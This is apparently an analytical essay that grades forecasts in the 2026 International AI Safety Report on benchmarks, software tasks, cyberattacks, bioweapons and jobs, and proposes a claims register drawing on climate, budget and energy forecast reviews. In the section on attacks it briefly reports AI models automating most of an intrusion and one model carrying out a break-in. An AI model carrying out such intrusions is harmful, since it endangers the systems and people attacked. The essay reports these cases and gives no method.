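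A lenient grader could point to Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark, which came between the forecast and the result. The forecast was also about "undergraduate-level" problems, but a technical supplement in the same section describes FrontierMath as research-level mathematics, with about a quarter of the problems at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad. The label makes little difference to the verdict, because even if every problem the best system missed had been in the easiest quarter, the system would have solved 76% of that quarter.

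The experts had also predicted little more than steady gains. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best score had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of the year, and a straight line through those two figures reaches 55% around the middle of 2027. The starting point is open to dispute, because AI Digest used 24% for the start of 2025, and by that figure the score had hardly moved by October.

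The software forecast was also too slow. If AI could complete 30-minute tasks with 80% success in February 2026, and that task length doubled every seven months, it would reach three hours in August 2027. METR measured slightly more than three hours in May 2026, about 15 months earlier. A strict grader would declare the forecast void, because it was conditional on the trend continuing and the trend sped up.

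Someone could also argue that the forecast hasn't come true yet, because completing a three-hour test task isn't the same as completing a software project. Bengio and colleagues warned that the test tasks leave out the messy features of real work, such as incomplete information, and that 80% success is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions.

Recent figures already pointed to faster growth than a doubling every seven months. The October article by Bengio and colleagues put the 50% time horizon at about 40 minutes in January 2025 and over two hours in August. That is at least a tripling in seven months, or a doubling about every four and a half months. Two measurements are weak evidence compared with a six-year trend, so using the seven-month doubling from the longer trend was defensible. Showing both rates would have given readers a better idea of how soon the forecast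 might come true.

Whether automation of long tasks was "infeasible" depends on what "reliable" and "long" mean. In the list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that agents can "reliably complete" some half-hour tasks, which matches the length AI managed with 80% success. If 80% success counts as reliable and three hours counts as long, the statement was out of date within about three months. But they also include multi-day projects in a table of things that most experts agree AI can't do. If "long" means several days, the May measurement doesn't contradict the statement. The statement was fair in February under either reading, but without a stated length and success rate, readers can't tell when it stopped being true.

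The claim about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, holds up better. An outside reviewer put their lag at about three to six months by mid-2026. The best evidence against the claim is a chart caption in the 2026 edition, which gives the lag as approximately one year. The chart combines 39 benchmarks into one scale, so a different mix of tests might have put the lag at the time of the November update slightly above a year.

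### Attacks, weapons and jobs

The forecast about cybercrime comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and Bengio and colleagues passed it on with 95% to 100% confidence. If a grader reads that as a probability and the forecast is true, its Brier score is at most 0.0025 and its log score at most 0.05. If the forecast is false, its Brier score is at least 0.90 and its log score at least 3.0.

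The claim is so easy to satisfy that a good score on it would mean little. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the work in an intrusion, which arguably makes the claim true already. However, Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, so a grader who requires a measurable rise in successful crime would leave the claim unresolved.

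The 2026 edition says that AI cannot carry out autonomous attacks and that nobody has reported one. The claim about reports appears to have been correct. The claim about ability is doubtful because an Anthropic model carried out a break-in in January 2026, which the company overlooked until August. Bengio and colleagues can't be blamed for missing the break-in, because they used evidence published before December 2025. But a lack of reports was weak support for the word "cannot".

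The claim has a reasonable defence. People had set the model a hacking task, and one break-in doesn't prove that AI can dependably carry out every stage of an attack. The body of the section is worded more carefully than its key points, and says AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". A grader who used that wording would probably call the statement fair.

Only modest evidence supports the biological statement. Bengio and colleagues cite a trial, published by Anthropic, in which AI without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone. The participants worked on stand-in tasks because a realistic test could break national security laws or weapons treaties. Earlier trials had found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used weaker models. Bengio and colleagues also cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed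 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

"Suggest" is a fair word for this evidence, and the same passage includes the caveat that larger studies are needed. A harsher grader could object that "substantially more" is hard to reconcile with a heading in the section that describes the evidence of real-world help as "mixed". Knowing how to solve a laboratory problem is also different from being able to make a weapon, and the International AI Safety Report acknowledges in this section that novices would still need equipment, materials and practical skill.

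The employment statement is based on national studies from Denmark and the United States, which found no discernible relationship between overall employment and either the use of AI or an occupation's exposure to it. Saying that the evidence "shows no effect" goes slightly further, because there could be an effect too small to detect. In October, Bengio and colleagues had used the safer word "limited" to describe the effects on the labour market as a whole.

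The 2026 edition cites research that found falling employment among young Americans in the most exposed jobs, and a British study that found slower hiring at exposed firms. Critics could therefore call even the milder wording too reassuring, but the executive summary does mention declining demand for early-career workers in the same sentence as the claim about overall employment. Todd's later judgement that AI hadn't had large effects on employment by autumn 2026 also supports the original statement.

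### The hedge and the numbers behind it

The section on future capabilities expands on the report's ungradable hedge about progress by 2030 with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In one, progress stalls and AI still needs a lot of human help. In another, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and works towards broad goals on its own.

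In 2030 a panel could choose the scenario that best fits events, but it couldn't score the forecast, because Bengio and colleagues describe all four scenarios as plausible without saying how likely each one is. A forecaster who gave rapid acceleration a 90% chance and one who gave it 1% could both accept that description.

The same section does give probabilities for something close to acceleration. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Graders could score these estimates after agreeing on a deadline and a measure of progress. The executive summary omits the estimates and includes only the hedge.

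### How many could be graded?

Eight of the nine statements can be given some kind of verdict, but only two, the claims about open-weight models and FrontierMath, can be graded more or less as written. For the other six, the grader has to interpret a word such as "reliable", "substantially" or "enhance", or decide what to do when a forecast's condition isn't met. Another grader could reasonably disagree with several of the verdicts.

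Only three of the gradable statements are dated forecasts, and all three rely on other people's work. The cybercrime forecast came from a government agency, the FrontierMath forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and the software forecast from METR's trend. A grade for the report therefore mainly measures how well its writers chose and explained other people's forecasts.

The success rate depends on which claims are sampled. Most sentences in the 2026 edition summarise published research, so a random sample would mainly test whether the summaries were accurate. Including claims that were easy to get right would also raise the rate. For example, Bengio and colleagues wrote that at least 12 companies had frameworks for managing severe AI risks, and the 2026 edition lists frameworks from exactly 12. That claim is correct, but it doesn't show how well the writers can judge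 where AI is heading.

The statements about FrontierMath, software and autonomous attacks all lean towards underestimating AI, but this may have a single cause, because better reasoning and better agents would help AI with all three.

### Two figures for the same year

Anyone who grades the 2026 edition in 2030 will find conflicting figures for growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. In the key points on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write that it could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. A few paragraphs later, they write that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold if the recent trend continues.

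The larger figure assumes growth of about five times a year, which gives 3,125 after five years. The text doesn't explain the smaller figure. It equals three years of growth at the same rate, but it would also fit five years of growth at about 2.6 times a year. A technical supplement describes existing trends as leading to a 10,000-fold rise between 2023 and 2030, which implies growth of about 3.7 times a year. At five times a year, the rise would be about 78,000-fold.

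Suppose training compute grows 500-fold by 2030. A supporter could quote the 125-fold figure and say growth was four times as large as expected, while a critic could quote the 3,000-fold figure and say growth fell short by a factor of six. It would be fair to grade both figures and print their assumptions beside them, though a strict grader might reject both because they are worded only as what "could" happen.

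The efficiency estimates have a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues write that if training methods keep improving at the upper end of current estimates, models could reach the same ability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But the upper end is a sixfold gain each year, which would save far more than that over four years. A total gain of 10 to 100 times works out to about 1.8 to 3.2 times a year.

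A grader needs to know whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of the year, because the difference can change a verdict. The seven-month trend in software tasks gives a little over 50 hours at the start of 2030 but about 170 hours, roughly a working month, at the end. This may explain why the key points predict tasks of several days if progress continues at its current rate, while the OECD's scenario of continued progress has AI completing month-long tasks.

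### Claims that lose their place

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise from the most advanced AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, according to a footnote.

The International AI Safety Report dropped these topics for good reasons. Careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and the narrower scope was meant to complement a United Nations scientific panel that considers AI's broader effects. But there is now no obvious place to review the previous edition's claims about the dropped topics.

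Parts of the dropped topics still appear under other subjects, which makes old claims harder to trace. Copyright comes up in a discussion of what companies disclose about their training data, and electricity use in a discussion of whether power shortages will slow AI. The electricity discussion includes a projection that AI computing will need about as much electricity as Austria or Finland by 2026. The projection is now due for grading, but a reader checking the series' claims about the environment might not think to look there.

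A change of scope can also distort the overall success rate. Suppose an edition made 20 checkable claims, 15 of them on topics that the next edition keeps. If 12 of those 15 came true but only one of the other five did, a review of the surviving topics would report 80% instead of the true 65%. If the dropped claims were the more accurate ones, the record would look worse than it was. The United Nations panel might take over the dropped topics, but it would have little reason to grade claims it didn't make.

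## How could a recurring assessment grade itself?

Climate scientists, budget forecasters and energy statisticians already publish checks of their own past projections, so a recurring assessment of AI wouldn't need an entirely new method.

### Climate: a wrong model or wrong inputs?

A projection of global warming can be wrong because the model's climate reacts too strongly or too weakly to greenhouse gases, or because the modellers assumed the wrong emissions. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated these two errors for 17 projections from 1970 to 2001.

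They first compared projected and observed warming in the years after publication. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. They then took account of radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences cause:

Implied response = 3.7 × warming ÷ increase in forcing

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the result is the warming per doubling. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

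The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published in 1988. It projected about 54% too much warming, and critics used it against climate models. But the forcing in the scenario also grew 27% too fast. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model overstated the warming for a given forcing by perhaps 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

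The table gives skill scores for four projections, with "no change" as the baseline.

| Projection | Skill over time | Skill relative to forcing | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 | Errors that cancelled out |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 | Model reacted too weakly |
| Hansen's middle scenario, 1988 | 0.48 | 0.79 | Forcing too high |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 | Forcing too high |

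Mitchell's projection had two errors that offset each other, so it looks excellent if one doesn't check the forcing. Like several others from the 1970s, it left out gases other than carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made the response too strong. The scores are uncertain, though. Mitchell's is 0.41, with a range from −0.26 to 0.90.

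"No change" was a fair baseline in the early 1970s, when many scientists thought the world had been cooling. By 1990 it was much easier to beat, and a baseline that continued the existing trend would have been a harder test for the later projections. One of the graders worked at the NASA institute that had built Hansen's model, so the group was not completely independent. They published their data and code, which lets others check the result.

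The IPCC adopted this comparison in its Sixth Assessment Report. Its chart *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* plots a selection of old projections twice, once against time and once against forcing. The selection includes projections from the IPCC's own first four reports and one by Rasool and Schneider that was clearly wrong.

The chart covers only global temperature, so it leaves out nearly all the statements the IPCC has labelled "likely" or "very likely". Climate Lab Book, a scientist's website, has tracked one such statement. In 2013 the IPCC judged that average temperatures in 2016–2035 would likely be 0.3°C to 0.7°C above those of 1986–2005, and the years up to 2021 fell in the warmer half of that range. In 2021 the site's owner changed the description of his charts from "updated from" to "based on" IPCC figures, after what he called IPCC legal requests. Organizations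 that want outsiders to check their assessments' claims should give them permission in advance.

The size of the error also depends on the period and measure chosen. Hausfather (2017), in *How well have climate models projected global warming?*, put the error of Hansen's middle scenario at only about 30%, but he counted from 1970, which included 18 years that had already passed when Hansen published. He also found that the models in the IPCC's fifth report showed warming 16% faster than observed since 1970. The observations use water temperatures at sea, while the usual model figures use air temperatures. When he used the same mix of temperatures for both, the gap shrank to 9%.

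#### The same split for AI

A forecast of AI capabilities also combines an input, such as the growth of training compute, with an assumption about how much ability that input will produce. For the time horizon, the relationship can be written as:

Doublings of time horizon = doublings of compute × time-horizon doublings per doubling of compute

Suppose an assessment predicts that compute will double four times in two years and that the time horizon will double once for every two doublings of compute. Here are three invented outcomes.

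| | Compute doublings | Time-horizon doublings | Ratio | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | – |
| Outcome A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | The compute forecast |
| Outcome B | 4 | 4 | 1 | The assumed ratio |
| Outcome C | 2 | 2 | 1 | Both, but the errors cancel |

In outcome C, the forecast looks perfect to anyone who checks only the time horizon. If compute then grows at the predicted rate for two more years and the ratio stays at 1, the time horizon will rise 16-fold instead of the predicted fourfold.

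The split is less clean for AI than for the climate. Physics gives a reason to expect a steady relationship between forcing and warming, but there is no comparable reason to expect one between compute and AI capabilities, and that relationship also changes as training methods improve. Companies often keep their compute figures secret, so a grader would have to work with estimates. The assessment must also state a single assumption about compute, which the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* didn't do.

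Authors could use the split to excuse any wrong forecast by blaming the inputs. But a government that prepared for the wrong level of AI ability is helped little by learning that only the compute forecast was wrong. The assessment should therefore compare its forecasts with events first, then use the split to explain any misses.

### Budgets: a legal duty to look back

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the government's official economic and budget forecasts. Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, it must assess the accuracy of its earlier forecasts at least once every financial year, publish the result and put it before Parliament.

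The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) includes a large forecasting error. In March 2024, the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in the coming financial year, but the government borrowed £152 billion. The OBR breaks such differences down by cause.

| Cause of the difference | Spending | Tax and other receipts |
|---|---|---|
| New government policy | +£26 billion | +£1 billion |
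| The economy | +£18 billion | +£20 billion |
| Forecasting methods and judgement | +£19 billion | −£20 billion |
| Reclassification | +£1 billion | −£1 billion |
| Total | +£64 billion | About zero |

The receipts forecast was almost exactly right, but only because two errors of £20 billion cancelled out. A table of totals would have hidden both. Dividing up the errors also keeps the OBR from being blamed for policies it couldn't include. The law forbids it to consider what alternative policies would do, so its forecast couldn't include the new government's spending increase in autumn 2024.

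The OBR also compares itself with other forecasters, who underestimated borrowing by a similar amount. But in early 2023 the OBR predicted inflation of 0.9% for 2024, while the typical outside forecaster predicted 2.4% and the result was 2.5%. Differences in timing may explain part of this gap, since energy prices were moving quickly. The OBR mainly attributes its error to underestimating how long inflation would last.

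These reviews have led the OBR to change its methods. It had assumed that indirect effects, such as higher wages, would add 25% to the direct effect of energy prices on inflation, but later concluded that the figure was closer to 50%.

For the five-year comparison in its 2026 review, the OBR focused on a July 2020 scenario rather than its official March 2020 forecast, which came out just before Britain's first pandemic lockdown. It explained the choice and published the March figures in a supplement. The July scenario is more informative, but forecasters who choose afterwards which forecast to grade will sometimes pick the more flattering one. An AI assessment should specify which of its forecasts will be graded when it publishes them.

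### Energy: an assumption that keeps failing

For decades, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has compared its long-range projections with what actually happened. According to its *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), the EIA's main projections of total American energy use were off by an average of 9.2%. Its projections of solar power were off by 46.2%, and about four out of five were too low.

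Part of the solar error comes from the EIA's rule that its main projection assumes current laws stay the same and temporary policies end on schedule. Congress repeatedly extended the tax credits for wind and solar power, so the assumption kept failing in the same direction. An AI assessment that assumes "current safeguards" or "no new regulation" in every edition could develop a similar bias. If an assumption fails in several editions, the assessment should include a second projection without it.

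A recurring assessment also needs to check whether outcomes fell within its projected ranges. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) shows that natural gas production in some years exceeded even the projection for unusually plentiful supply.

The EIA's averages also show how a poor measure can produce an absurd grade. Its projections of net petroleum imports were off by 487.5% on average, largely because actual imports fell close to zero, where even a small error is a huge percentage. Percentage errors would cause the same problem in grading AI claims about rare events, such as the number of serious AI-assisted attacks in a year.

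The 2025 edition replaced the tables of average errors with charts of trends. The EIA also released more of the underlying data, but readers can no longer use a simple average to see whether accuracy has improved. The EIA lists the next release date as "TBD". The OBR's legal duty makes it harder for its review to lapse.

### A procedure for an AI assessment

These practices suggest eight steps, the first five before publication. The steps centre on a claims register, which lists a report's checkable statements and the rules for judging them.

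1. List the claims. An editor collects every checkable statement in the executive summary and key points. The writers may add to the list but not remove anything, and outside readers nominate some claims of their own.
2. Give each claim a class, such as forecast, conditional forecast, statement about the present or summary of evidence. Hedges that fit any outcome also go on the list, with the label "cannot be graded", so that readers can see how many there are.
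3. Write the resolution criteria and a date. The criteria name the source of evidence, the version of any benchmark, and what to do if the source disappears. Someone who didn't write them then tries to imagine an outcome that would leave the claim undecided.
4. Record probabilities for the forecasts. Each author writes one down privately before seeing anyone else's. If the answers are close, the register gives the average. If they aren't, it lists every answer without names.
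5. Record a baseline and the main assumptions. The baseline might be "no change", the existing trend or the median answer of an outside panel. An outside institution keeps a dated copy of the whole register.
6. Appoint graders who did not write the claims. Two of them judge each claim separately, without seeing the authors' probabilities, and a third decides if they disagree.
7. Publish dissent. An author who rejects a verdict can print a short reply beside it, but the verdict stands.
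8. Print the results as a chapter of the next edition. The chapter covers every claim in the register, including pending and void ones and those on topics that the new edition has dropped. For each miss, the writers explain what went wrong and what they have changed.

Setting the date in the third step at the end of September could avoid a year's delay in grading. If the evidence cutoff for later editions of the *International AI Safety Report* is again at the start of December, a claim that resolves on 31 December will miss the next edition and won't be graded until the following year's.

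Some of the later steps also have precedents. The OBR grades itself but also has outside reviewers, including Kevin Page of the University of Ottawa, who wrote an *External review of the Office for Budget Responsibility*. The IPCC publishes reviewers' names and comments, along with the authors' replies. Its *First Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* for a single chapter runs to 297 pages, far longer than a few paragraphs of dissent about grades would be.

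#### When the authors can't agree

Experts on AI often disagree too much for one number to represent them. A range such as "10% to 80%" is hard to score, so it is better to keep the individual answers. Suppose five authors give an event probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%. The average is 40%. If the event happens, the Brier score of the average is 0.36, while the authors' own scores average 0.43. This is an example of a general rule:

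Average of the authors' scores = score of their average + variance of their answers

The variance is never negative, so the average probability always scores at least as well as the authors do on average. Here the variance is 0.068, which is the gap between the two scores before rounding.

An assessment could therefore publish 40% as its joint forecast without anyone having to change their mind. It should also publish the five individual answers, because five people who all believe 40% would produce the same joint forecast, and a reader deciding how much to prepare would want to know whether the five agreed. Over several editions, the answers would also show whether one camp has been consistently more accurate.

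#### How much work would it take?

The estimate below is for a register of 60 claims, 24 of them forecasts. The times are assumptions.

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria | 60 claims × 1.5 hours | 90 |
| Have a second person test them | 60 claims × 30 minutes | 30 |
| Collect probabilities | 20 authors × 24 forecasts × 5 minutes | 40 |
| Grade every claim twice | 2 graders × 60 claims × 1 hour | 120 |
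| Settle disagreements | 15 claims × 2 hours | 30 |
| Write replies | 10 replies × 2 hours | 20 |
| Write the chapter | Two weeks | 80 |
| Total | | 410 |

That is about ten weeks of full-time work for one person, or roughly four hours for each of 100 contributors. An hour per verdict is more than enough for clear claims but may be too little for a disputed claim about harm. Even if everything took twice as long, one person could finish in about five months.

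### Rewriting a vague sentence

"AI could make cyberattacks much more damaging in the coming years" is an invented example of a common kind of claim that nothing could prove false. A register entry for it might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Class | Forecast |
| Question | Will attackers use an AI agent in a cyberattack in 2027 or 2028 that causes at least $500 million in direct losses? |
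| Evidence | A national cybersecurity agency of a G7 country states publicly that an AI agent carried out most steps of the attack. The loss figure comes from the agency, a court or the victims' accounts. |
| Deadline for evidence | 30 September 2029 |
| Assumption | The leading AI companies keep safeguards at least as strict as today's. If they don't, the graders say so beside the verdict. |
| Probability | Average 32%, with individual answers from 10% to 65% |
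| Baseline | 20%, the median answer of an outside panel asked in the same week |

The question can be graded, but it is narrower than the sentence. It would resolve No if a hundred attacks each did $10 million of damage, even though the total would be $1 billion. It would also resolve No if a government kept an attack secret, or if a person directed the AI at every step of one.

The lost meaning can be estimated. Suppose the authors think there is a 60% chance that AI really will make attacks much more damaging. If it does, they see a 50% chance that an attack will meet the criteria, and if it doesn't, a 5% chance. The probability of a Yes is then

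0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32

This is where the 32% in the entry comes from. A reader who mistook it for the authors' level of concern would think they were about half as worried as they are. A Yes would also be stronger evidence than a No. It would raise the chance that the original warning was right from 60% to 94%, while a No would lower it only to 44%.

Two or three questions would cover more of the original meaning. One could be about total losses in a yearly survey of businesses, and another about what AI agents can do in a controlled test. The register should also keep the original sentence, and graders should write a short judgement of it alongside the scores. That judgement will be less precise than the scores, but it may be closer to what readers wanted to know.

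### Objections

#### Authors will retreat to safe claims

Authors who expect a grade may fill the register with near-certainties. Measuring the improvement over the baseline removes most of the benefit. If an author's probability p is correct and the baseline says b, the author's expected Brier score is better than the baseline's by

(p − b)²

An author who correctly says 97% when the baseline says 95% gains 0.0004. One who correctly says 60% when the baseline says 20% gains 0.16, or 400 times as much.

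Authors could still leave out a difficult subject altogether. The OBR can't do that, because the law requires it to publish forecasts at least twice a year. The EIA's 2022 review used a standard set of 27 measures. An AI assessment's authors could likewise commit to answering the same set of perhaps ten questions in every edition, whether or not they expect to get them right. The outside readers' nominations would help with the rest.

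Some retreat would be healthy, since readers may not lose much when an author deletes a dramatic sentence after being asked what evidence would count against it. The danger is that authors will also drop sincere warnings about unlikely disasters because they expect them to be graded as misses. Stating a low probability in the register protects authors who give such warnings.

#### Governments will resist numbers

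Governments negotiate the wording of the IPCC's summaries, and *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) notes that this has led to the removal of sections. In a similar process, governments would probably not approve a sentence that gives a 30% chance of a serious failure in a particular country's AI industry.

The *International AI Safety Report* has more freedom because its chair controls the text. The experts could also publish a register in their own names, as a technical annex that governments would receive but not approve. Governments have already accepted some numbers, since the IPCC's likelihood scale defines its terms numerically.

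However, officials may ignore an annex they had no say in, and Hughes and colleagues argue that people who must act on an assessment should take part in making it. As a compromise, governments could propose questions for the register but not change the probabilities or verdicts. They know which outcomes would affect their decisions, so their questions might be better than the authors'.

Hughes and colleagues also advise new scientific panels to reflect on their successes and failures and change their practices accordingly. Their advice concerns a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance, but a government that funds an AI assessment could ask for the same thing.

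#### Outcomes arrive too late

This problem is severe for climate assessments. The IPCC publishes a full round of reports every five to eight years. Hausfather and colleagues left its 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of temperature data were too few to draw many useful conclusions.

AI changes faster than the climate, and within months it was clear that the software forecast in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had underestimated the pace of progress. A register could favour questions that resolve within two years and include yearly probabilities for more distant ones. Pending claims would stay on the register from one edition to the next, even if their authors had left.

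The reply is much weaker for catastrophes, because a register can test only the early steps towards them. The results chapter should therefore present grades for near events separately from forecasts of distant dangers, without a combined score.

#### Most of an assessment describes evidence

This objection is largely correct, and a forecasting score alone would give a misleading picture of a document that mainly summarises research.

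Graders can still check summaries in two ways. They can read the cited studies and judge whether a summary sentence described them fairly at the time, and they can see whether larger or better studies have since supported the finding. If a sentence passes only the first check, the authors accurately reported weak research. If many findings fail the second check, the authors probably need stricter standards for the evidence they put in the executive summary.

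Neither check would reveal omissions. To find those, the graders could list the ten most important developments since the last edition, preferably with help from people who hadn't read it, and then look for each one in the old text. An omission isn't always a failure, because some events are impossible to foresee. But if most of the missing developments concern the same subject, the next edition probably needs more authors who know about it.
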